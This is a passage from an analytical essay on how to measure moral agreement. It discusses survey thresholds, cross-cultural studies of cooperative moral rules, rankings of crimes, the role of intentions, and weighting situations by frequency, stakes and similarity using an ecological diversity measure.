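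Small changes near the threshold can also alter which acts count as agreed types. Gallup asks about 750 people about each act, with a margin of error of five percentage points. In 2025, 75% accepted divorce and 74% called polygamy wrong, so divorce met the 75% threshold for an agreed type and polygamy did not. In 2026 the figures were 74% and 77%, which reversed the two classifications. Both changes are within the margin of error, and the share of agreed types stayed at 20%.

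Excluding people who gave no clear verdict, as Boespflug did, would give every act on the 2026 list a majority and raise the share of acts that meet the lowest threshold from 85% to 100%. For example, 49% called abortion acceptable, 41% called it wrong, and the rest gave neither answer. Excluding that last group would raise the acceptable share to 54%.

Gallup's figures also show how much a sample's politics can affect the results. According to the Miami Herald's *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets*, 73% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans call abortion acceptable. In a group with ten Democrats for each Republican, roughly Boespflug's ratio of liberals to conservatives, 68% would call it acceptable.

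### Principles and their applications

Asking about particular circumstances often increases agreement about abortion, but it reduced agreement about democracy in two well-known American studies. For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), James Prothro and Charles Grigg surveyed 244 registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. About 95% to 98% agreed with each of five general statements, such as that a minority should be free to criticise the majority's decisions.

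Prothro and Grigg then asked about ten applications of the principles. About 79% would allow a speech in favour of government ownership of railways and big industries, 63% a speech against churches and religion, and 44% a speech by a Communist in favour of Communism. About 81% thought an elected Black mayor should be able to take office, but only 46% thought an elected Communist should. At a 90% threshold, all five principles were agreed types but none of the ten applications were, so the agreed share of all fifteen statements was 33%.

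Asked whether only taxpayers should vote on tax-funded projects, just 21% gave the answer that Prothro and Grigg considered democratic. If nearly everyone else supported the restriction, this type of situation would count as agreed at a 75% threshold, although most people would be agreeing to reject the democratic principle. Prothro and Grigg, however, were measuring how far people apply democratic principles.

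Herbert McClosky's *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964) found a similar gap among about 1,500 members of the public. He treated 75% agreement as the threshold for consensus. About 89% believed in free speech for everyone whatever their views, but half agreed that a book with wrong political views did not deserve to be published. He also surveyed about 3,000 politically active people, recruited from the delegates to the 1956 party conventions, and only 18% of them agreed with the statement about books.

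Neither study shows that people were always contradicting themselves. Someone can think a minority should normally be free to speak and still make an exception for a party that would abolish elections. It is harder to reconcile free speech for *everyone* with banning a book for its politics. The wording may also have exaggerated the gap. Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out. This would increase support for the general principles but reduce the number of democratic answers when the democratic answer was to disagree, as with the statement that people should not let an elected Communist take office.

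John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus (1979) argued in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* that questions about Communists and atheists make people look tolerant if they like those groups. They instead asked each person to name the group they liked least, and then asked about that group's rights. They concluded that much of the apparent rise in American tolerance since the 1950s came from changes in which groups people disliked.

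The GSS still asks about fixed groups, but a wider range of them. NORC lists eighteen civil liberties items, three for each of six kinds of people: atheists, racists, Communists, militarists, homosexuals and Muslim clergy. These items and the "least-liked group" method can give opposite results. Suppose two people would each silence only the group they like least, which is Communists for one and racists for the other. They give the same answer about "the group you like least", but opposite answers about both Communists and racists.

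## Moral rules said to hold in every society

The highest figures for moral agreement come from comparisons between whole societies. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) reported that 961 of 962 observations from 60 societies, or 99.9%, presented cooperative behaviour as morally good. In Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Oliver Curry concluded that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". But each observation was a judgement that the researchers had found in a paragraph of ethnography, the written description of a society's customs. The 99.9% is therefore a share of recorded remarks, not of people or situations.

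### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Curry and his co-authors tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They predicted that every society would regard all seven as good.

The researchers took their evidence from the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies. They collected paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under "Ethics" or "Norms", and found more by searching for other headings and keywords. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the researchers read them all and decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis,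 then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. They found that 761 paragraphs contained a judgement about at least one of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Positive observations | Negative observations | Societies with a positive observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 (73%) |
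| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 (72%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 (53%) |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 (58%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 (15%) |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 (90%) |

When every observation has equal weight, a behaviour counts for more if ethnographers wrote about it more. Property has 219 observations, while dividing disputed resources has only 17.

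If we instead treat the societies as respondents and the seven behaviours as types, the result depends on how we handle behaviours that an ethnography doesn't mention. If we ignore these gaps, the societies agree on all seven types. If we require positive evidence from at least 90% of societies, they agree only on property. They agree on two types if we require 75%, and on six if we require more than half.

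Ignoring cases where the archive doesn't mention a behaviour is more reasonable, because the ethnographers were not trying to test this theory. Curry and colleagues also found more of the seven behaviours in societies that the archive describes in more paragraphs. But ignoring these cases leaves little evidence for some of the rules. Even if 28% of all societies condemned dividing disputed resources, a random sample of nine societies would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them.

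That behaviour was rare partly because the researchers defined it narrowly, as sharing that ends or prevents a dispute. The third coder at first included ordinary sharing, and so found the behaviour in 148 paragraphs where the other two had not. They settled on the narrower definition. The ethnographies contained plenty of praise for generosity, so a broader type would have appeared in many more societies.

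The single negative observation came from the Chuuk, a Micronesian people. According to one ethnographer, they admire a person who steals openly, because doing so shows dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk value respect for property, so the society still counted as positive. If the researchers had split theft into open and secret theft, the Chuuk might have agreed with the other societies about secret theft but not about open theft.

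Curry and his co-authors explain the exception as a case in which dominance outweighed property. Their theory allows for this, since it predicts that people will condemn a form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a larger one. This makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any approval of theft or betrayal could be explained the same way unless someone specifies in advance which form of cooperation is larger.

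### What the seven rules leave open

Under the coding instructions, a society could receive a positive code for the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights", without any information about which acts its members approved of. Both phrases, like "unjustified deception", already imply a moral judgment.

Some of the seven types also combine opposite verdicts. Reciprocity, for example, included both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise. A society that requires a man to avenge his brother and one that requires him to accept the killer's apology would both count as valuing reciprocity. Curry and his co-authors review earlier studies of narrower questions, which found much less uniformity. Only 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. Vengeance by a group of relatives was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and a moral duty in 38.

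Fairness has the same problem, because the coders accepted both equal division and division according to effort. In a comment published with the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a shared reward. Although both players could sincerely say that people should be fair, the one who had done more thought it fairer to divide the reward in proportion to work, and the other thought it fairer to split it equally.

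Curry and his co-authors acknowledge that societies differed considerably over who could own what, including whether people could own each other. They add that narrower categories would have been less common. Two societies can both insist on respect for property but disagree about whether helping a slave to escape is theft or rescue.

The rules also don't specify whom people must treat in these ways. The codebook describes the property rule as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that praises raids on its neighbours can satisfy it. The earlier research suggests that loyalty depends on the group. Loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 cultures (93%), while loyalty to the wider society reached that level in 60 of 84 (71%). *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people objected less to wrongs that happened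 long ago or far away, or that local authorities had approved.

The largest gap concerns conflicts between the rules. Besides the Chuuk case, the researchers found 18 descriptions of conflicts between two of the seven values, half of them between family and group. They had the impression that some societies put family first and others put the group first, but they could not measure this. The philosopher David Wong, in another comment on the study, gives an example from China. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. The two could agree on the rules about family and property and still disagree about whether the son should report the theft.

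Seven values can conflict in 21 pairs. Adding one type of situation for each pair to the original seven gives 28 types. The study is compatible with agreement on 25% of these types, if societies agree on every rule but on none of the conflicts, or on 100%, if they also agree on all the conflicts.

The seven behaviours also do not cover everything that people moralise. The psychologist Paul Bloom mentions sex and the treatment of the dead, and Smith and Kurzban mention eating beef and selling kidneys. Curry and his co-authors suspect that cooperation will turn out to explain many of these norms. Even if they are right, the 99.9% figure excludes norms on which societies are known to disagree.

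Bloom also proposes a simpler universal, that people everywhere object if a stranger punches them in the face. Curry and his co-authors reply that people judge harm by its context, condemning battery, approving of punishment and self-defence, and remaining neutral about some kinds of competition. Dividing harm into these types may well reveal agreement that a single question about violence would hide. But people who disagree about a particular beating often disagree about whether it was battery or punishment.

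### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the research to another 196 societies from the same archive by replacing human coders with a computer program that counts words. They listed words and phrases associated with following or violating each of the seven rules, consulted colleagues, then used a database of related words to find more. People still had to remove mistakes, such as the database treating "member" as a word for male genitalia as well as for someone in a group. The researchers also left out "own", which can indicate property but also appears in phrases such as "her own family".

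They again found evidence of most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people obtained food. The results for bravery are not directly comparable to the earlier ones because the new version of that category also included generosity.

The larger sample makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual, and counting words, unlike the earlier yes-or-no coding, can measure how much a text discusses a value. However, word counts give even less information about verdicts on particular acts. Passages about people who forbid all theft and people who forbid only theft from relatives could use the same vocabulary. So could passages about people who resolved a conflict between family and group in opposite ways.

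### Ranking crimes

In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), Robinson and Kurzban argued that intuitions about justice are specific, nuanced and widely shared. They said that people agree across demographic groups and cultures about a core of wrongs: physical aggression, taking things without consent and deception in transactions. Many criminal law theorists at the time thought that people disagreed widely about what offenders deserve. Kurzban is the psychologist who later objected that people interpret fairness to suit themselves.

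Jones and Kurzban claim in *Intuitions of Punishment* that people rank these wrongs by blameworthiness in much the same way. People can do this and still disagree about what to punish. Suppose Grace and Imran both rank five acts from least to most serious: keeping too much change, taking a colleague's umbrella, shoplifting a coat, burgling a house, and robbing someone at knifepoint. Grace thinks only the last two should be crimes, and Imran thinks all five should. They agree about the order of all ten possible pairs, but disagree about whether to criminalise three of the five acts.

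*The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) quotes sceptics who accept that people may agree to some extent about relative harm, but who see "great variation" in how serious people think crimes are in absolute terms. A survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, listed in the supplement to the study of 60 societies, provides some evidence against them. According to Curry and colleagues, it found a general consensus about the appropriate amount of punishment as well as the ranking.

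Agreement about rankings also depends on how finely researchers divide offences. Suppose Grace and Imran are now ranking four offences and disagree only about whether a burglary is worse than an assault. They agree about five of the six pairs, or 83%. Adding six offences that both find easy to place raises their agreement to 44 of 45 pairs, or 98%. Replacing the burglary with three similar burglaries and the assault with three similar assaults instead lowers it to 68%, because they now disagree about every pairing of a burglary with an assault, which is nine of the 28 pairs. A high figure is therefore stronger evidence of agreement when the offences are close in seriousness.

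Three law professors challenged the idea of a universal core. In *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010) argued that a theory of punishment should explain both why people agree and why they disagree about whether an act deserves punishment. In a later comment, *A Core of Agreement*, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) accepted that the mental mechanisms behind judgements of wrongdoing are largely universal, but said that the judgements vary significantly between cultural groups. They objected that the method for identifying the core leaves out whatever makes people differ over what counts as theft or rape.

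Robinson and his co-authors answered that the critics had misunderstood their claims about the core. They had never said that people agree about all of criminal law. They insist that the evidence also reveals disagreement "about whether the conduct should even be criminal", in a passage that Braman, Kahan and Hoffman quote with approval. The critics also welcomed Jones and Kurzban's statement that social environment is crucial in forming people's intuitions.

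The objection about what counts as theft is partly about how finely offences are divided. Nearly everyone can recognise that a man who breaks into a house and takes a television has done wrong, without first agreeing on a definition of theft, so a concrete scenario avoids the problem with words such as "murder". But a list of clear cases leaves out the man who takes discarded food from a supermarket's bins. Adding ten versions of his case would reduce the measured agreement, while adding ten more burglaries would increase it. Robinson and Kurzban can therefore be right about clear cases while their critics are right about disputed ones. Dividing offences differently would not settle their other disagreement, about how much of the agreement comes from evolution and how much from culture.

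### Accidents and excuses in ten societies

Researchers can test how much disagreement a broad rule hides by keeping the act the same and varying the reason for it. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports such a test with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or growers. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community.

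Participants heard stories about theft, hitting someone, poisoning a village's water and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, while in others the person acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment, and what others would think of them.

Overall, the odds of a rating one point more severe were five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. But intention had no significant overall effect in two of the societies, the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa in Fiji. It mattered most for theft, where it multiplied the odds by 20, and least for the food taboo, where it multiplied them by 1.5. The effect of intention also varied most between societies for theft. Respect for property, the most widespread of Curry's seven rules and the one with the most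 evidence behind it, therefore covers acts that societies judge quite differently.

People in Los Angeles largely excused a man who took someone else's bag because it looked like his own. Among the Himba, the people of Yasawa and the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, intention made little or no difference to judgements of theft. If "taking another person's bag" is counted as one type, people in all these places condemn it. If it is split into deliberate and mistaken taking, they agree about the first but not the second, so the share of types they agree on falls from 100% to 50%.

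Splitting can reveal agreement as well. Barrett and colleagues also tested five possible excuses for hitting someone:

| Reason for hitting someone | Effect on people's judgements |
|---|---|
| Self-defence | An excuse in every society |
| Needing to reach a bucket to put out a fire | An excuse in every society |
| Mistakenly believing that a fight was real | An excuse in some societies but not others |
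| Mental illness | An excuse in some societies but not others |
| Believing that hitting weak people is good for them | Not an excuse in any society |

The societies treated three of these five reasons alike. Researchers would have found agreement everywhere if they had asked only whether anything can excuse hitting someone. Had they asked only whether hitting is wrong, they would have missed both the shared excuses and the disputed ones. These judgements are averages for each society, so people within a society may disagree too.

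Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that the impression that some societies ignore intentions also results from treating very different situations as one. They point out that, in the 2016 data, differences in how societies judged the four kinds of wrong accounted for about twice as much variation as differences in how much societies considered intention overall.

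They make the same objection to a count of societies with "strict liability", where the penalty for a harm is the same whether or not it was deliberate. Researchers classified 16 of 38 societies this way, but the evidence was usually about homicide. The Gikuyu of Kenya are on the list because of such evidence, although they judge people by personal qualities such as honesty and generosity.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports a similar contrast in Madagascar. People there say that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet they distinguish accidents from deliberate harm when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills a neighbour's chicken. Surveys only about incest and surveys only about broken buckets would therefore give opposite impressions of how much the Malagasy agree with people in Los Angeles.

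### Sauer's argument from agreement

Philosophers have long used moral disagreement as evidence against objective moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because people disagree about what is. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, reverses the evidence but reaches a similar conclusion:

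1. If there were moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, we would expect to find a lot of moral disagreement.
2. We do not find much moral disagreement.
3. Therefore, moral realism is false.

Facts that do not depend on our opinions can be hard to discover. People investigating the causes of disease, for example, disagreed for centuries. The first premise may seem surprising because people often overlook this and expect objective facts to produce agreement.

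The second premise depends on how we count agreement. It looks strong if the types are Curry's seven rules, since no society in the sample rejected any of them, but much weaker if the types include mistaken theft, revenge against a repentant killer, and reporting one's father to the authorities. American surveys found a similar gap between agreement on general principles of democracy and agreement on their applications.

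The first premise needs the same unit. Suppose realism predicts that societies will disagree about three out of ten detailed kinds of theft. They could disagree about those three and still all say that theft is generally wrong. Someone who counted only the general rule would find no disagreement and conclude that realism had failed, even though the amount of disagreement was what it predicted. To avoid this mistake, a defender of Sauer's argument would have to say how much disagreement realism predicts for a particular set of types, and then measure disagreement about those types. It is hard to see how anyone could derive such a number from realism alone.

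Moral agreement also has competing explanations, however finely situations are divided. Some realists think people agree because they have converged on moral truths. Curry and his co-authors think people everywhere value cooperation because they face the same problems, which would explain the agreement without independent moral facts. They also suggest that morality feels objective because what promotes cooperation doesn't depend on our preferences. A realist might accept that explanation and say that facts about what promotes cooperation are the moral facts.

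Finding very little disagreement would not be evidence against every form of realism. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, points out that realism claims only that some moral truths are objective. If widespread agreement on a rule is evidence that it comes from human needs rather than independent facts, realists could still look for objective truths among the matters people disagree about.

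The same issue affects the traditional argument from disagreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* concedes in a footnote that realism could survive a single fundamental disagreement, such as whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity. But someone could count that as ten disagreements by asking whether people must give at least 21%, at least 22%, and so on up to 30%.

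## Weighting situations by frequency, stakes and similarity

A dispute about whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity can be split into ten parts, but it counts as ten disagreements only if each part has a weight of one. If the parts instead share the weight of the original dispute, splitting it leaves the total unchanged. Additive weights like these are the best reply to the counting problem.

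The partition with three agreed types and one contested type had an agreed share of 75%, which splitting could raise to 99% or lower to 1%. With additive weights, the same splits leave it unchanged:

| What someone splits | Weight of each piece | Agreed weight | Contested weight | Share agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Each agreed type into 33 | 1/33 | 99 × 1/33 = 3 | 1 | 75% |
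| The contested type into 297 | 1/297 | 3 | 297 × 1/297 = 1 | 75% |

The share can still change if people judge the pieces differently. Suppose the contested type is "switching off a patient's life support", and half of its weight comes from cases where the patient asked for this, which nearly everyone would allow. Splitting the type by whether the patient asked moves half a unit of weight to the agreed side and raises the share to 3.5/4, or 87.5%. Unlike the rise to 99%, this rise reveals something about people's opinions.

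However, additive weights preserve whatever weights someone starts with. A person who starts with 99 agreed types and one contested type, each with a weight of one, gets 99% agreement however they split the types afterwards. We therefore need a reason for the starting weights. They could depend on how often situations happen, how much is at stake in them, or how similar they are to other situations on the list.

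### Counting what actually happens

Gert claims "total agreement in the overwhelming number of situations in which moral decisions are made". The most natural way to test this is to count every occurrence of a situation, which gives more weight to the types people encounter more often.

Weighting by frequency also requires deciding what counts as one occurrence. Gert says that most moral matters are so uncontroversial that people make no conscious decision about them. He also points out that a person can obey the moral rules while asleep, and towards everyone at once, including people they know nothing about. He uses these points to distinguish moral rules from moral ideals such as relieving pain, which nobody can follow all the time. But if each instance of obeying a rule counts as an occurrence, the number of occurrences on which people agree is almost unlimited.

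Suppose Nadia makes ten conscious moral decisions in a day, and people disagree about all ten. If only conscious decisions count, the rate of agreement is 0%. If each of her 960 waking minutes without stealing also counts as a case of agreement, the rate is 960/970, or 99%. If she breaks none of Gert's ten rules and each minute counts once per rule, the rate rises to 99.9%. Counting each person she does not steal from would bring it even closer to 100%.

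The same method can also increase estimated disagreement. Some utilitarians think a well-off person does wrong by keeping money that could save a stranger's life. If Nadia is well off, each minute she keeps her savings could count as a contested occurrence. Adding 960 of these minutes to the ten decisions and the 960 minutes without stealing lowers the share of agreement from 99% to about 50%. Gert would leave them out because his rules rarely require helping distant strangers, but people disagree about that too.

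Counting only conscious decisions would exclude all these minutes, but even the number of decisions someone makes about lunch is not obvious. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* traces a popular statistic to a 2007 study by Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal. They asked 154 people how many decisions they made each day about eating and drinking, and the average answer was 14.4. They then asked how many decisions people made about when, what, how much, where and with whom to eat at a typical meal. Multiplying these answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks gave an average of 226.7. Wansink and Sobal interpreted the difference as more than 200 "mindless" decisions a day.

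Researchers at the institute instead attribute the difference to a known bias in which people give higher estimates when asked about the parts of a question separately. Claassen, Mata and Hertwig add in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions* (2025) that existing theories of decision-making offer limited guidance on how to define such decisions.

Estimates of moral agreement also depend on how many decisions we count. Suppose Omar thinks Nadia should not have eaten a beef sandwich for lunch, but has no objection to when, where, with whom or how much she ate. Their agreement about lunch is 0% if we count it as one decision and 80% if we count it as five.

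### Asking people about the past hour

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a unit in advance. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled their smartphones at five random times a day, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., for three days. Each time, participants said whether they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the previous hour.

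Participants sent 13,240 reports. In 28.9% of them, they reported an event: 15.3% moral and 13.6% immoral.

The study counted each report about the past hour at most once, so an hour with three lies had the same weight as an hour with one. An hour without stealing counted only if the participant thought of not stealing as a moral act, which few people would. The study therefore excludes nearly all the cases where people follow moral rules without thinking about them, which could push the share of situations people agree on towards 100%.

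However, the reports record experiences, and one act can produce many experiences. If a hundred participants read about the same theft, they could send a hundred reports of it. Participants were more than twice as likely to learn about an immoral act as a moral one, so weighting situations by these reports would overcount the kinds of wrongdoing people talk about.

The results also show how much frequency weights can differ from equal ones. Hofmann and colleagues sorted the events into eight kinds. Care or harm was the most common (50.6%), followed by fairness (13.9%) and honesty (12.8%), while liberty accounted for only 3.3%. If people agreed about every event involving care or harm and disagreed about all the rest, estimated agreement would be 12.5% with the eight kinds weighted equally and 50.6% with them weighted by frequency.

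The study does not measure agreement, because participants classified their own events and nobody asked whether other people would classify them the same way. To compare religious with non-religious participants, the study also had 249 outside judges rate descriptions of acts that participants had committed. The judges rated the two groups' deeds as equally right and equally wrong on average, but these averages don't show how much the judges disagreed about any particular deed.

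Participants' moral views may also have affected which events they reported. Liberals mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty more often than conservatives did, and conservatives mentioned loyalty, authority and sanctity more often. If one person thinks swearing at a priest is a moral matter and another does not, the only sign of their disagreement is that the second person doesn't report it.

Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, suspect that the 28.9% figure is too high. Asking people repeatedly about morality may help them notice moral events, but it may also lead them to search for something to report. Atari and colleagues compared three other ways of measuring how common morality is:

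| What they examined | Sample | Proportion with moral content |
|---|---|---|
| People's estimates of their own conversations | 581 people | 21.5% |
| Short recordings of daily life that contained speech | 50,961 recordings from 542 people | 4.7% |
| Facebook posts | 111,886 posts by 3,822 people | 2.2% |

Atari and colleagues conclude that morality may be much less prominent in everyday life than people think. But part of the gap between the estimates and the recordings could come from the difference between counting conversations and counting recordings. If a conversation lasts as long as ten recordings, only one of which mentions anything moral, the conversation "touches on" morality, but only 10% of the recordings do. Their results are also compatible with Gert's claim that most moral matters are too obvious to require a decision, since people would then have little reason to talk about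 them.

Researchers could measure frequency-weighted agreement by collecting a random sample of events, describing each one without a verdict, and asking a panel to judge it. The proportion of events on which enough of the panel agreed would estimate S. The researchers would not have to divide all situations into types first, but they would still have to decide what counts as an event and how much detail to include. This method would provide little information about rare situations, because a sample of 1,000 events has only about a one in ten chance of including a kind of event that makes up one in every 10,000.

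Frequency-weighted agreement can also change without anyone changing their opinion. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 moral decisions a year, and people agree about all of them except ten that concern assisted dying. The rate of agreement is 99%. If the law changes and the hospital makes 110 assisted-dying decisions a year, while the other 990 decisions stay the same, the rate falls to 90%.

### Weighting by what is at stake

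If we count every occurrence equally, a broken lunch appointment gets as much weight as a decision to go to war. Someone who calls moral disagreement a serious problem may mean that people disagree about decisions with large effects, and probably does not mean that people encounter disagreement often. To measure disagreement about such decisions, we could weight situations by the number of people affected or the amount of harm done.

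In this invented example, people agree about three types of act that happen often and disagree about one that happens rarely:

| Type | Result | Occurrences a year | People affected each time | Total affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise because something more fun came up | agreed | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 |
| Shoplifting | agreed | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Selling a car with faulty brakes | agreed | 50 | 2 | 100 |
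| Flooding a valley to build a dam | contested | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The share agreed is 75% if each type counts equally, and over 99.9% if each occurrence does. Weighting by the number of people affected lowers it to 20% (10,000/50,000), because a single decision about a dam then outweighs 9,950 wrongs that everyone condemns.

These weights are additive because they are totals. The average number of people affected each time is not additive. Dividing shoplifting by day of the week could produce seven types with the same average as the original, which would make their combined weight seven times as large.

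The totals depend on who counts as affected. Besides the 40,000 people who lose their homes, the dam might supply electricity to two million others. Including them lowers the share agreed from 20% to about 0.5%. Weighting by the number of people affected also gives losing a home the same weight as being stood up for lunch. If we ignore the electricity and count losing a home as a hundred times as bad as each of the other harms, the share is about 0.25%.

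People disagree about these choices for the same reasons that they disagree about morality. Gert identifies several sources of the disagreements that well-informed, impartial people cannot resolve, including different views about who morality protects and different rankings of harms. Anyone calculating the stakes has to take a position on both. The stakes of an abortion include a death if the foetus has full moral protection, but are mainly the effects on the woman if it has none. Someone who thinks animals matter morally may give meat-eating more weight than every other issue, while someone who thinks they do not may give it hardly any.

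One solution is to calculate the share of agreement twice, once with each side's estimate of the stakes. If the results are close, the dispute about stakes makes little difference. If they are 20% and 0.25%, neither figure alone fairly describes how much people agree.

Even when people agree about who matters and how bad each harm is, weighting by actual harm makes a rule seem less important the more people obey it. Where nearly everyone obeys the rule against murder, few people are murdered, so murder gets little weight. To avoid this, we could weight a rule by how much harm it prevents, which for murder requires estimating how many people would die if everyone knew that killing was allowed. Gert's procedure for justifying violations relies on similar estimates, but he says that people's beliefs about how others would behave are another source of disagreement that they cannot always resolve.

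### Correcting for near-duplicates

Weighting by frequency or stakes gives no weight to situations that have never happened. Weighting by similarity can include them, because it divides each type's weight by the number of near-duplicates on the list, counting the type itself. If someone lists 33 versions of each of the three agreed types, each version gets a weight of 1/33 and the share of types agreed on returns to 75%.

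Most similar situations are not exact copies, so this method needs degrees of similarity. Let Zᵢⱼ be the similarity between types i and j, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. The weight of type i is then 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every type on the list, including itself:

wᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ

Suppose each group of 33 versions has nothing in common with the other groups or with the contested type. The result depends on how similar the versions within a group are:

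| Similarity between versions | Weight of each version | Share agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1/17 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 1/29.8 | 77% |
| 1 | 1/33 | 75% |

Adding near-duplicates therefore has only a small effect on the share, as long as the similarity scores are high enough.

### A method for counting species

Ecologists have the same problem when they measure how diverse a community of animals or plants is. The number of species depends on how biologists classify them, and a count treats six kinds of barnacle as being as diverse as six completely different animals. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, proposed a measure that takes similarity into account:

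D = (Σ pᵢ(Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼpⱼ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of individuals that belong to species i, and the sum in D includes only species that are present. The quantity (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between a member of species i and an individual chosen at random. Leinster and Cobbold call it the species' "ordinariness", because it is high when many individuals in the community belong to that species or similar ones. The number q can be zero or higher, and higher values give rare species less influence. The formula is undefined when q is 1 or infinite, so they use its limits in those cases.

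The result D is an effective number of species. A community of five equally abundant, completely dissimilar species has a diversity of 5 for every q.

In their example, three completely dissimilar species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community. Biologists then reclassify the largest as two species of 30% each. When q is 0, each species contributes its proportion divided by its ordinariness to D. Before the change, each contributes 1, so D = 3. If the two new species were completely dissimilar, D would rise to 4. But if their similarity is 0.9, each has an ordinariness of 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57 and contributes 0.3/0.57, or about 0.53. The two unchanged species still contribute 1 each, so D is about 3.05.

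| q | Before reclassification | After, ignoring similarity | After, with similarity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 3.57 | 2.26 |
| Infinite | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.75 |

This formula measures variety, but we can adapt it to measure agreement by weighting each moral type i by pᵢ(Zp)ᵢ^(q−1), where pᵢ is the proportion of occurrences that belong to type i. Splitting a type into identical parts then divides its weight among them, for any value of q.

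The share agreed still depends on q. If the four types of lie in the earlier table have nothing in common, the share agreed at a threshold of 0.9 is 50% when q is 0, the same as counting each type once. It falls to about 18% when q is 0.5 and to 4.1% when q is 1, the same as counting occurrences. Choosing q means deciding how much the frequency of a situation should matter, and the formula provides no basis for that choice.

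The adapted weights also depend on frequencies, so we again have to decide what counts as one occurrence. They give no weight to a type that has never occurred, just as listing a species that is absent from a community doesn't change the community's diversity.

### Where the similarity scores come from

Leinster and Cobbold acknowledge that there is no single correct way to assign similarities. They argue that diversity depends on which characteristics someone cares about, so one community can be more genetically diverse than another but less functionally diverse.

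The choice of similarity values can reverse a comparison. Leinster and Cobbold used data on six species of butterfly from two layers of an Ecuadorian rainforest, the canopy and the understorey below it. When q is 2 and the species have nothing in common, the canopy has a diversity of about 3.7 and the understorey 3.2. If species of the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the canopy falls to 2.4 and the understorey to 2.8. The canopy becomes the less diverse layer because most of its butterflies belong to one genus. They say they chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but they argue that treating related species as having nothing in common is worse.

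People can choose a biological characteristic to suit their purpose, but they often disagree about which moral similarities matter. Gert mentions a dispute about whether a terminally ill patient who refuses food and fluids differs morally from one who refuses medical treatment. Suppose people agree that patients may refuse treatment, disagree about food and fluids, and agree about the only other type on the list, which is unlike either. The share agreed is 67% if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common, and 75% if they are identical in every way that matters. Someone who thought them identical would also find it odd that other people judged them differently.

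Researchers could instead estimate how similar two questions are from how closely people's answers to them correlate. But the correlation is undefined when everyone gives the same answer to one of the questions, so this method would fail for the types with the most agreement.

Weights can be based on similarities without frequencies. In *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, Leinster and Meckes (2015) proved that some mix of species maximizes diversity for every value of q at once. For a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt, the best mix is close to a quarter for each frog and half for the newt. Using such a mix as weights would let us include situations that have never happened. However, the best mix sometimes leaves out a type of situation. If one type has a similarity of 0.8 to each of two others, and those two have a similarity of only 0.3 to each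 other, the first type gets no weight, so people's opinions about it do not affect the share.

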